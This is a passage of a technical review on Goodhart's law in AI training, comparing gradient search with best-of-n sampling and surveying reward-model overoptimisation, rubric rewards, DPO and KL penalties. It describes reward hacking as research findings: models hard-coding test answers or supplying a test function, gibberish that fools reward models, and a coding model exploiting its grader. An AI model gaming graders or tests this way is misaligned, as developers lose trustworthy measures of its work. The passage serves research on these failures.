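That omission has become important. A pretrained model has read about tests, graders and ways to cheat them, so its starting policy may already give exploits a noticeable probability. For example, a model can infer from the prompt's mention of the unseen run_tests() function that it could supply the function itself. Whether a flaw in a grader is harmful can therefore depend on whether the model would think of exploiting it.

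In a 2025 follow-up essay, Turner distinguishes hard-coding test answers from seeking reward for its own sake, and says the original argument was only about reward-seeking. Turner also accepts that language models have a concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins, and has come to consider reward-seeking more likely since 2022. But a model can exploit a proxy, in the sense that proxy error rises, without seeking reward. A model that hard-codes answers out of habit gets the same score as one that does it to get reward, and a policy gradient reinforces both.

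## Whether gradient search exploits a proxy more than sampling does

Gradient training and best-of-n tend to reach different proxy scores, which makes it hard to tell whether one exploits a proxy more than the other. Comparing points with the same proxy score avoids this problem. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, co-author of the taxonomy of Goodhart's law, asked whether, among points with the same high proxy score, those that local search finds have lower true value than those that random sampling finds.

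### The same score by two routes

Garrabrant's protocol needs a true function V, a proxy U and a distribution μ of starting points. The experimenter samples one set of points directly from μ. For the second set, the experimenter samples from μ and then runs a local search on U, such as gradient steps, from each point. The experimenter then compares the average V of the two sets, using only points whose U lies in the same narrow, high band.

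Local search usually reaches higher scores than sampling for the same effort, and some people who replied to Garrabrant thought this was the only reason to worry about local search. Comparing the two methods at the same score removes this effect. Any remaining difference in V comes from which points with that score each method tends to reach.

Best-of-n must match random sampling on this test. It multiplies each output's probability by a factor that depends only on the output's score, so outputs with the same score keep the same relative probabilities and the same average V. This argument doesn't cover gradient ascent, which moves each point to a place that depends on the slopes along the way. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning on a language model either, because rewarding one output also changes the probability of similar ones.

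Garrabrant's motivating case was rocket design. In one procedure, an AI system optimises designs to a written specification, and people sample its designs until they approve of one. In another, the system also optimises for the approval of an accurate model of a human. Human approval works like a held-out test set in the first procedure, but it is no longer an independent check in the second, because the search has optimised for it. Garrabrant suspected that approval remains a good guide to value across a large sample of designs, but that local search can raise approval with little effect on value. Garrabrant acknowledged that the first procedure might be less safe than it looks, because people might have to sample a vast number of designs before approving one. Someone replied that if the second procedure also took many samples, its design would only barely be approved, and the two procedures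 would be about equally worrying.

### An experiment with small networks

Evan Hubinger and Peter Schmidt-Nielsen ran the test on functions with ten inputs between 0 and 1. The true objective, V, was a tanh network with three hidden layers of ten neurons, trained for 5,000 gradient steps on 1,023 random data points. They trained V because untrained networks were so smooth and so alike that a proxy learned them too easily. The proxy was a second network of the same shape, trained for 1,000 steps on the values of V at 50 random points.

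They drew a million points uniformly and made a second set by moving each point 50 gradient steps up the proxy. Then they sorted both sets by proxy score into bands with a radius of 0.01 and compared the average V in each band. They repeated this ten times and averaged the results. At equal proxy score, the gradient-optimised points had fairly consistently lower V than the random ones.

Two checks supported this. Within any band, the two sets' average proxy scores differed by at most about 0.01. Choosing the best of 100 random points gave the same V as plain sampling, as it had to.

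The result reversed when they trained the proxy to match the gradients of V at the sampled points instead of its values. Gradient-optimised points then had higher V than random points with the same score.

### Why the result can go either way

Both results make sense if one compares two rates. Let b be how fast expected V rises with the score among random points, and let s be how much V rises per unit of U when random points take a small gradient step:

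b = Cov(U, V) / Var(U)

s = E[∇U·∇V] / E‖∇U‖²

Suppose V and the error W are independent Gaussian random functions with mean zero, whose statistics are the same at every point and in every direction. A random point with score y has an expected V of by. A point that starts at score u and climbs a short way to y has an expected V of bu + s(y − u). At equal score, the climber's expected V is therefore higher by

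(s − b)(y − u)

Here b is Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(W)), and s is the same fraction with mean squared slopes in place of variances. Gradient search does worse than sampling when the error W is rougher than the goal V, that is, has steeper slopes relative to its variance. If V and W have equal variance but W varies over distances a tenth as long, b is 0.5 and s is about 0.01. If W varies over distances ten times as long, s is about 0.99 and gradient search does better. Slopes change over a long climb, so comparing s with b is only a guide to which method does better, not by how much.

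A network that fits 50 values has little error at those points and an unknown error between them, so its error probably rises and falls over short distances. A network that fits 50 gradients has roughly the right slopes at those points, and its errors in value build up gradually. This difference in smoothness would explain the reversal.

But the second proxy also had more information. Fifty gradients in ten dimensions contain 500 numbers, ten times as many as fifty values. More information improves a proxy, but it needn't reverse the sign of the gap. If a proxy that fits values has errors of size e that vary over a distance h, the spacing between data points, its slope errors are of order e/h. With more data both e and h shrink, so the slopes improve more slowly than the values, and s should stay below b. On this reasoning, a proxy trained on 500 values would show a smaller gap with the same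 sign. Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen didn't report that control, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the kind of information from the effect of the amount.

### Designs improved on a learned surrogate

Engineers who design molecules, materials or robots face a larger version of the same problem. In offline black-box optimisation, they fit a surrogate network to a fixed set of past designs with measured values, then improve a design by gradient ascent on the surrogate. The surrogate is U and the real measurement is V. Studies in this field rarely hold the proxy score fixed, so they are better evidence about whether a learned proxy's gradients are reliable than about Garrabrant's exact question.

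In *Learning While Searching*, Obeed and Jian (2026) measured those slopes directly, in a related setting where the search can query a simulator as it goes. The task was to find 15 design parameters that produce a given response curve. Because the simulators were differentiable, Obeed and Jian could compare the surrogate's gradient with the true one. When they regularly retrained the surrogate on all the designs so far, a small step along its gradient reduced the true error at 92% of test points on one benchmark and 79% on another, with median cosines of 0.77 and 0.43 between the two gradients. When they only corrected the surrogate at each newly proposed design, which fixes its value there but not its slope, a step reduced the true error at 47% of test points on both benchmarks, no better than chance.

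The retrained surrogate never had true gradients to learn from either, so a surrogate can learn good gradients from values alone if it has enough values in the region the search visits. Without retraining, the median final error on the first benchmark was 442 times higher. In that case, random changes to single parameters of the best design produced 87% of the progress, and the gradients contributed little.

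Gradient matching has a mixed record when data are scarce. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (Fadhel, Tran and colleagues, 2026) gave each method only the worst 1% of the designs in a dataset. Match-Opt, which aims to match the slopes of V, beat plain gradient ascent on two robot tasks but lost on all four DNA and RNA tasks. It had done better with full datasets in *Learning Surrogates for Offline Black-Box Optimization via Gradient Matching* (Hoang, Fadhel and colleagues, 2024), the paper that first tested it. The table gives the normalised true value of the best of 128 final designs.

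| Task | Plain ascent, 1% of data | Match-Opt, 1% of data | Plain ascent, full data | Match-Opt, full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot | 0.734 | 0.859 | 0.271 | 0.931 |
| D'Kitty robot | 0.831 | 0.912 | 0.895 | 0.957 |
| DNA, length 8 | 0.782 | 0.438 | 0.954 | 0.977 |
| DNA, length 10 | – | – | 0.966 | 0.924 |
| RNA 1 | 0.475 | 0.129 | – | – |
| RNA 2 | 0.497 | 0.119 | – | – |
| RNA 3 | 0.317 | 0.166 | – | – |
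| Hopper controller | – | – | 0.780 | 1.572 |
| Superconductor | – | – | 0.699 | 0.732 |

The two studies started the search from different designs, so their scores can be compared only within each study. Three methods scored 0.438 on the DNA task with almost no variation between runs, which suggests that the search got stuck at its starting designs. These low scores may therefore not reflect poor gradients.

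Match-Opt uses only measured values, so it has no more information than ordinary regression. For two designs x and x′, the difference in V equals the integral of V's slope along the line between them. Match-Opt penalises the squared gap between this difference and the same integral for the surrogate. But the surrogate's integral is just U(x′) − U(x), so the penalty is

(W(x′) − W(x))²

Averaged over all pairs of data points, this is twice the variance of the error, which ordinary regression also minimises, apart from a constant offset. The practical method also compares successive designs in sequences of increasing value, approximates the integral numerically and adds an ordinary regression loss, and its gains must come from choices like these. It therefore avoids the extra information in Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen's second proxy, but it doesn't repeat their test, because it never fits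 true gradients.

Hoang and colleagues also prove a bound on how much true value a search can lose by following the surrogate's gradient instead of V's. For m steps of size λ, the loss is at most

mλℓ(1 + λμ)ᵐ⁻¹ · max‖∇V − ∇U‖

where ℓ bounds V's slope and μ (here a number, not a distribution) bounds how fast that slope changes. Each step adds a displacement of at most λ times the slope error, and later steps can magnify it. The bound needs the largest slope error anywhere in the space, which a finite set of values can't supply.

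Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues proposed an earlier remedy in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021). In their tests on the Ant task, plain gradient ascent ended with a best design whose true score was 0.293, although the training data included one that scored 0.565. Plain ascent clearly beat the best training design on four of the other six tasks. While the surrogate is still learning, the conservative method takes 50 gradient steps from training designs, then lowers the surrogate's predictions for the resulting designs and raises them for the training data. In a later comparison by Hoang and colleagues, this method scored 0.885 on Ant, and plain ascent scored 0.271.

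That comparison also included CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that samples variations on good designs and uses no gradients. On Ant, its best design scored 0.974, far better than plain gradient ascent's. But gradient ascent's median design had a higher true value than CMA-ES's on five of the six tasks. These results don't support a general rule that gradient search exploits a surrogate more than other kinds of search do.

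*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) attributes the basic difficulty to poor coverage of high-value designs in the data, whether the search uses gradients, evolution or another optimiser. Accurate predictions on the data may not help. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) bounds how often a surrogate ranks a near-optimal design below a worse one. The bound is 4/γ² times the sum of the mean squared errors on the two groups, where γ is the smallest difference in true value between them. It is weak when γ is small, and the data may contain no near-optimal designs on which to measure the error. The paper also identifies conditions under which no offline method can avoid over-optimistic extrapolation.

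### Broad basins and adversarial examples

One reply to Garrabrant argued that local search might be the safer method for rockets. Many designs close to a working rocket almost work, and small improvements can turn them into working ones. A rocket that spells out a message to the evaluator is more fragile, because small changes spoil the message. Random sampling finds each kind of design in proportion to the volume of its high-scoring region, whereas gradient ascent finds it in proportion to the size of its basin, the set of starting points from which ascent leads there.

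Suppose high-scoring working designs are 100 times as common as high-scoring tricks, so sampling returns a trick about 1% of the time. If the working designs' basins are 1,000 times as large in total as the tricks' basins, gradient ascent returns a trick only 0.1% of the time. But a narrow peak can have a broad base, as Maxwell noted in the same discussion. If the tricks' basins are half as large in total as the working designs' basins, gradient ascent returns a trick a third of the time. The argument therefore depends on the relative size of the tricks' basins, which can't be inferred from their fragility at the peak.

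Adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that cause a network to make large errors, are evidence against that assumption. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of d inputs, with weights of equal size c. Changing every input by ε in the direction that raises the score adds εcd. Changing each by ε in a random direction typically moves the score by only about εc√d. With 10,000 inputs, the deliberate change moves the score about 100 times as far. An exploit can therefore lie close to ordinary inputs, in the direction of the gradient, and still be almost impossible to find at random.

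Whether this makes gradient search worse than sampling at equal score depends on the starting distribution μ. If μ consists of ordinary photographs, sampled images with a high "panda" score mostly show pandas, while adversarial images with the same score may show anything. If μ consists of random pixels, the high-scoring samples show nothing recognisable either, and the two methods could do equally badly.

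Learned reward models have similar flaws. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), about 1% of a policy's meaningless outputs scored above good reference answers before reinforcement learning, and all of them did by the end. The outputs were meaningless throughout, so the result shows that training can find exploits, but not that it finds worse outputs than sampling does at the same score. If the starting rate were 1% for every prompt, 100 samples from the starting policy would include at least one such exploit nearly two-thirds of the time. Best-of-n sampling from an ordinary language model would be much less likely to find one, because such a model seldom writes gibberish.

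*Reward Under Attack* (2026) examined two models that score the steps of a mathematical solution. High rewards occupied narrower regions around optimised adversarial text than around random text. This suggests that optimisation can find exploits even when high-scoring regions are narrow, although the comparison averages over only eight solutions.

Rarity affects other methods too. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates exact results for a small set of outputs and two proxies with the same maximum error. The starting policy has a true reward of 0.31. When the proxy overrates rare bad outputs, flexible optimisation of the whole distribution raises the true reward to 0.67 and then lowers it to 0.40, while optimisation within a restricted family of distributions ends at 0.60. When the largest error is on an already common output, both flexible optimisation and best-of-n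 lower the true reward from the start, and with the restricted family it can fall to 0.04. Restricting the search therefore helps when it keeps the policy from reaching the outputs that exploit the proxy, but not when those outputs are already common.

### The same test on a network's weights

Gradient search does better in a version of Garrabrant's test from research on overfitting. The points are settings of a network's weights, U is accuracy on the training examples and V is accuracy on new ones. Researchers compare gradient descent with guess and check, which draws random weights until a network fits every training example, so that both methods have the same proxy score. Under the volume hypothesis, settings that generalise well fill most of the space of settings that fit the training data, so guess and check should do about as well as gradient descent.

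Guess and check is feasible only for tiny datasets. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) notes that a random function fits n binary labels with probability 1/2ⁿ, or about one in four billion for 32 examples. In its experiments, on datasets of up to 32 examples, randomly drawn networks did worse on new data than networks trained by gradient descent.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied larger datasets by using a method from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. They used image classifiers with about 76,000 to 152,000 two-valued parameters and 30, 300 or 600 training examples. Gradient descent's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew.

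Architecture also affects how well guess and check generalises. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves this for matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network. As the factorisation becomes wider, guess and check eventually does no better than drawing weights without looking at the training data, even in cases where gradient descent generalises well. With linear activations and suitably normalised weights, guess and check improves with depth until it generalises perfectly.

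These results don't apply directly to reward models, which can make the same systematic error on new prompts as on the training prompts. When they do, a policy that generalises well will exploit that error on the new prompts too.

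## Whether the true objective falls or levels off, and when

In theory, the true objective V can either fall or level off, depending on the proxy's errors and on the limits that training reaches. To find out which happens in language models, researchers need a V that they can measure throughout optimisation.

### The 2022 baseline

Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters as V. They generated pairs of answers to the same prompt, marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained proxy reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, either by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning with PPO, a policy gradient method.

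Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R(d) the average gold score relative to the start. Two formulas fitted the rise and fall of the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, α is the rate of the early gains and β determines how quickly they turn into losses. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The other formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so they don't expect it to hold near the start.

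These smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and the scores for single prompts are much less regular. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 samples, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The top sample of 100 was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34, although its proxy score was far higher. The top sample of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, the highest of all.

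### Where the curves peak

R peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is where log d = α/β − 1.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α/2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/4β | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL at the peak | α²/4β² | exp(2α/β − 2) |
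| KL at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times the KL at the peak | e², or about 7.4, times the KL at the peak |

A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum best-of-n score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.

If α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 148 samples. The score drops to 0.75 at 9 nats, or about 22,000 samples, and returns to zero at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. Under this law, someone who uses best-of-n can easily pass the peak but will hardly ever lose the whole gain, because doing so takes so many samples, a practical limit that gradient training does not have.

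The peak is much more sensitive to the constants under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n sampling. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the reinforcement learning peak comes at 7.4 nats, and reducing β by a fifth moves it to 20 nats. The same reduction moves a best-of-n peak at 4 nats only to 6.25. Gao and colleagues found that under reinforcement learning α was nearly the same for all proxy sizes, while β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, so larger proxies gave later and higher peaks.

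Training the proxy on more data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one because it started with a higher gold score, but its score peaked at almost the same KL. Only two policy sizes were compared, so this is weak evidence of a trend.

### The two methods at equal KL and at equal score

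Reinforcement learning took far more KL than best-of-n to produce both the rise and the fall in gold score. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL under reinforcement learning grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas under best-of-n it grows only with the logarithm of n.

The methods looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first had a lower gold score for a given proxy score, but later reached a higher peak. This comparison is the nearest thing to Garrabrant's test on language models, although it compares average scores rather than individual outputs with the same score. It does not support the idea that gradient training always exploits a reward model more than sampling does.

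### How much gain the data can support

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues derived one in September 2026. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a fraction p of all answers suitable. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they prove that no policy can beat the starting one by more than

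gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Each term in the minimum has its own short proof. The starting policy knows nothing about the rewards, so its expected gain is zero. A standard inequality limits how far a policy within K nats of it can raise an average, and for normal rewards the limit is

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2, for every t > 0

The tightest choice, t = √(2K)/σ, gives σ√(2K).

For the other term, M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which at most 2pM on average suit a given prompt. The data carry no information about answers outside these comparisons, so choosing one gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than choose the best suitable answer in the data. The best of m normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean, which leads to the bound.

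The bound is nearly attainable. With M comparisons, one can compare every pair among about √(2M) answers, rank them fully, and choose the best one that suits the prompt. Since log √M is half of log M, this method gets within a factor of about √2 of the bound when K and M are large. The attainable gain therefore grows as √min(log M, K), up to constants.

Extra data therefore helps little. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 600,000 raises √log M from 3.55 to 3.65, so the attainable gain rises by 2.7%. The useful KL budget also grows slowly, since doubling M adds at most log 2, or about 0.7 nats, to log M.

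The proof also implies that V need not fall. It uses an ideal proxy, which scores each answer at its expected true reward given the comparisons. With this proxy, any policy's expected true reward equals its expected proxy reward. A larger KL budget cannot lower the highest expected proxy reward the optimiser can reach, so V levels off without falling. Limited data therefore explains why the gain stops, but V falls only if the reward model is systematically wrong about the answers it scores highest.

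To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and formed up to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they then found the number of samples, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n gave the highest gold score on 128 other prompts.

Curves of the form a + b√log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in this peak when the labels were clean, and about 95% to 96% when noise had changed a third of them. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse. Log M fitted almost as well as √log M, explaining 99.0% of the variation against 99.2% for the smallest proxy with clean labels. Tests clearly distinguished log M from √log M only for the larger proxies with clean labels.

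The 2.7% figure also holds only if the constant a is zero. If 600 comparisons gave no gain, for instance, the fitted curve would imply a gain of about 9% from doubling 300,000 comparisons, though returns to data would still diminish steeply.

The law covers comparisons that someone collects in advance, without knowing which answers are good. Fresh labels on a policy's current outputs might be worth much more. Gao and colleagues worked out what their own formula implies if developers retrain the reward model k times at equal distances along the way, and each stretch follows the same law:

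R(d) = k · (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The peak then comes k times as far out and is k times as high, so four rounds would quadruple the gain. They didn't test this, and they warn that it must fail for large k because the formula breaks down over very short distances.

### Falls under rubric rewards

By 2026, many developers had replaced learned reward models with rubrics for tasks that have no checkable answer. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, such as naming the right diagnosis. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share met. The true objective V still falls under this reward, although explicit criteria look harder to exploit than a single learned score.

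In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, both this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate benchmark. They didn't train against the stronger judge because it cost 20 times as much.

On the medical benchmark, the largest model's gold and proxy scores both rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 percentage points to 44. On the science benchmark, the gold score fell by 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46% at step 600.

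As a remedy, Yang and colleagues also tried leaving a random part of each rubric out of the reward at every step, so that no criterion earned a reward every time. The table gives gold scores in per cent, with and without dropping about half of the criteria.

| Model and benchmark | Peak, full rubric | Steps 400–600, full rubric | Peak, dropout | Steps 400–600, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 31.2 | 28.2 | 31.5 | 30.1 |
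| 4B, medical | 27.9 | 23.2 | 28.8 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, medical | 19.8 | 16.3 | 19.8 | 16.3 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 69.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 63.4 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

The peak is the best of about 30 checkpoints, so noise alone would make it somewhat higher than a later average. Noise could explain part of the largest model's 3-point drop in medicine, but not a drop of 17 points or more in science. Dropout usually made the drop smaller and hardly changed the peak. Even with dropout, the largest model lost 16.4 points on the science benchmark by step 600.

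A judge that is too strict or too lenient by a constant amount could not make the gold curve bend downwards, but one whose errors change with the policy could. The answers also provide some evidence that the decline is real. Late in training without dropout, they were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

Other recent experiments found both falls and plateaus. In one run in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the policy's rating by its own judge rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating, on a separate scale, fell from 803 to 502. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that training language models directly on the visible reward in small gridworlds did not improve a hidden measure of safety and sometimes lowered it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*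 (2026) reports that a policy trained with a weak judge eventually stopped improving, and that stronger judges reduced exploitation but did not end it. When the rubric left out important kinds of failure, even strong judges that followed it favoured the trained model, while judges without a rubric favoured the original model.

### Why the highest scores decide

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, explain why a proxy that is right about most outputs can still lead to a fall. Rank the starting model's outputs by proxy score, from u = 0 for the lowest to u = 1 for the highest, and let v(u) be the true value of the output at rank u. They assume that both the proxy scores and the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The policy with the best proxy score for its KL multiplies the probability of each output by an exponential of its score. Writing λ for the optimisation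 pressure, its average true value is

V = ∫ v(u) λ exp(λu) du / (exp(λ) − 1), with u from 0 to 1

The KL depends only on λ, because changing which outputs have which scores doesn't change the distribution of scores. The errors matter only through v(u), and the factor exp(λu) gives by far the most weight to errors in the highest-scoring outputs. At λ = 10, where the KL is only 1.3 nats, the top tenth of outputs by proxy score has 63% of the probability and the bottom tenth has less than 0.01%.

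Suppose a proxy ranks 99% of outputs in the right order but puts the other 1% at the wrong end. The formula gives these average true values:

| KL (nats) | Perfect proxy | Best 1% scored lowest | Worst 1% scored highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 1.3 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| 3.6 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.37 |

A proxy that misses the best outputs lowers the true objective by about 0.01 at most. One that overrates the worst outputs does little harm at first but later ruins the policy, although the two proxies are equally accurate by most measures. The small initial effect agrees with the finding of Shang and colleagues that errors on rare outputs do little harm early in training.

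How far V falls depends on how bad the overrated outputs are. If the proxy reverses the order only within the top 10% of outputs, V ends at 0.9, because every output there is good. Conversely, Zhang and colleagues calculate that a proxy that ranks the top 10% correctly comes close to the best possible result at moderate KL, even if it misranks the rest.

They tried to use this in practice by making rubrics better at distinguishing between very good answers, where accuracy matters most. GPT-4.1 compared pairs of these answers and added criteria that told them apart. With four varied pairs per prompt, the rubrics' accuracy on pairs of strong answers rose from 40.3% to 47.9%, counting ties as errors. Models trained on the original medical and financial rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. Models trained on the improved rubrics also declined, but only late in training.

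### Curves with other shapes

A rise followed by a fall is only one possibility. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, distinguish four regimes for best-of-n and similar methods as the optimisation pressure increases:

- V improves throughout.
- V rises and then falls, which they call reward hacking.
- V falls and then rises, which they call reward grokking.
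- V declines from the start.

They relate each regime to the slope of v(u) at the lowest and highest ranks. The slope at the top determines what happens for very large n. The slope at the bottom is a less reliable guide, because even a single random draw usually comes from a higher rank. For example, if true value peaks at a rank of 0.2, best-of-2 can be worse than one draw even though v(u) rises at the lowest ranks.

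Khalaf and colleagues also state that V can turn at most once, for any bounded true reward. That is too general. Suppose an answer is correct if its proxy rank is between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.99, and wrong otherwise. The chance that best-of-n returns a correct answer is then

0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.99ⁿ

This rises from 41% for one sample to 63% for three, falls to 29% for 25 and rises to 95% for 300. The claim holds if v(u) itself changes direction at most once. Otherwise a developer can't conclude that a falling V will keep falling or that a rising V has no later peak.

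HedgeTune, an algorithm for finding the best n, relies on the true reward having a single peak and needs true rewards for a sample of answers. In the HedgeTune paper's experiments with small proxies trained on partly wrong labels, the gold score rose and then fell in some runs. When the proxy was always at odds with the gold score, it was best not to optimise at all.

### Training on preferences without a reward model

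Developers can also train a policy on human comparisons directly. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), increases the following margin for each pair, where y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the other:

β [ log( π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) ) − log( π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ) ]

In this formula, β is a setting that limits how far the policy moves, not Gao and colleagues' fitted constant. There is no separate reward model to exploit, so one might hope V would not fall.

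In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same margin. They measured quality by win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset. As the KL divergence increased, the win rate rose and then fell. With looser limits on KL, most runs of the largest model peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data.

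The timing rules out the simplest kind of overfitting, since the model had not yet seen any example twice. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss constraining the policy too little. The margin depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can grow while both answers become less likely and the lost probability moves to answers that nobody has compared.

The smallest model's win rate began to fall almost immediately, while that of the largest model trained with IPO fell little or not at all. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the same family as their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well, so these data give no reason to prefer either formula.

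### Abrupt falls as agents become more capable

All of these curves bend gradually as training continues, but a change in the agent's abilities can make the true reward fall more suddenly. The classic demonstration is in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which used agents much smaller than today's. Pan and colleagues designed nine flawed proxies for four tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game. For each task, they trained networks of different sizes, the largest between 100 and 10,000 times the size of the smallest. For five of the proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and for four of these it dropped sharply at a certain size.

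In one traffic task, the agent controlled some of the cars that had to merge onto a busy highway. The proxy was average speed and the true objective was a short average commute. Agents with small networks merged their cars, which slowed the other traffic a little. Agents with networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the ramp instead. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway kept their speed, but the passengers on the ramp never reached their destinations.

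Greater ability did not always lower the true reward. In the Atari game Riverraid, one proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true objective was the game score. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they also scored more points. Another proxy in the same game put too little weight on smooth movement. With this proxy, the true reward did not drop as networks grew, but it rose and then fell with longer training. Network size and training time are therefore not interchangeable measures of optimisation pressure.

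The evidence from language models is just as mixed. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger policies peaked at the same KL as smaller ones, and in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, they were less prone to decline. But *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a coding environment with a threshold like those Pan and colleagues found. Visible reward hacking appeared only in models above a certain size, the same models in which direct probes detected an understanding of how to exploit the grader. A law fitted to smaller models would not have predicted the change.

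## Whether staying close to the starting model prevents exploitation

In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the true objective V rose before it fell, so keeping the policy close to the starting model looks like a simple precaution. There is also a reason to expect it to work. Developers usually fit a reward model to outputs of the starting model, so its error should be small on similar text, whatever it does elsewhere. The standard method is to maximise a penalised objective:

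E[U] − β KL(π‖π₀)

A larger β keeps the policy closer to the start.

### What a limit on KL guarantees

Suppose the proxy error W always lies within a range of width M. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* applies a standard inequality to show how far the average error can then move:

change in average W ≤ M √(KL/2)

At 0.02 nats from the starting model, the average error can change by at most a tenth of M. At 2 nats, roughly the distance of best-of-20, the bound equals M, the largest change possible, so it no longer limits the error.

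*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes a related point about exploits. The penalty bounds how much the policy changes but not the direction of the change, so exploits are sure to stay rare only if they are rare at the start and the KL is small. If exploits have a starting probability p, they can reach any probability q for which

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL

If the starting model produces an exploit one time in a million, a policy whose KL divergence from it is at most 0.1 nats can produce exploits about 1.2% of the time, and a limit of 4 nats raises this to about a third of the time.

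### Extreme scores at almost no distance

These bounds require a limit on the size of the error. Kwa and colleagues prove that under heavy-tailed error no such guarantee exists, because a policy can reach any average proxy reward at any KL divergence from the starting model above zero.

The policy that shows this is easy to construct. Take the earlier example in which V is 1 or −1 and the error has a Student's t distribution. Pick a high score t. Raise the total probability of outputs scoring above t to 10/t, and scale down all other outputs evenly. Outputs above t score 1.5t on average, so they add 10/t × 1.5t = 15 to the average proxy reward, whatever t is. The KL is roughly

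(10/t) log( (10/t) / P(U > t) )

Under the starting model, P(U > t) shrinks like 1/t³, so the logarithm grows only like 2 log t, while the factor in front shrinks like 1/t.

| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t | Gain in proxy reward | KL (nats) | Largest possible change in V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 15 | 1.05 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 15 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
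| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |

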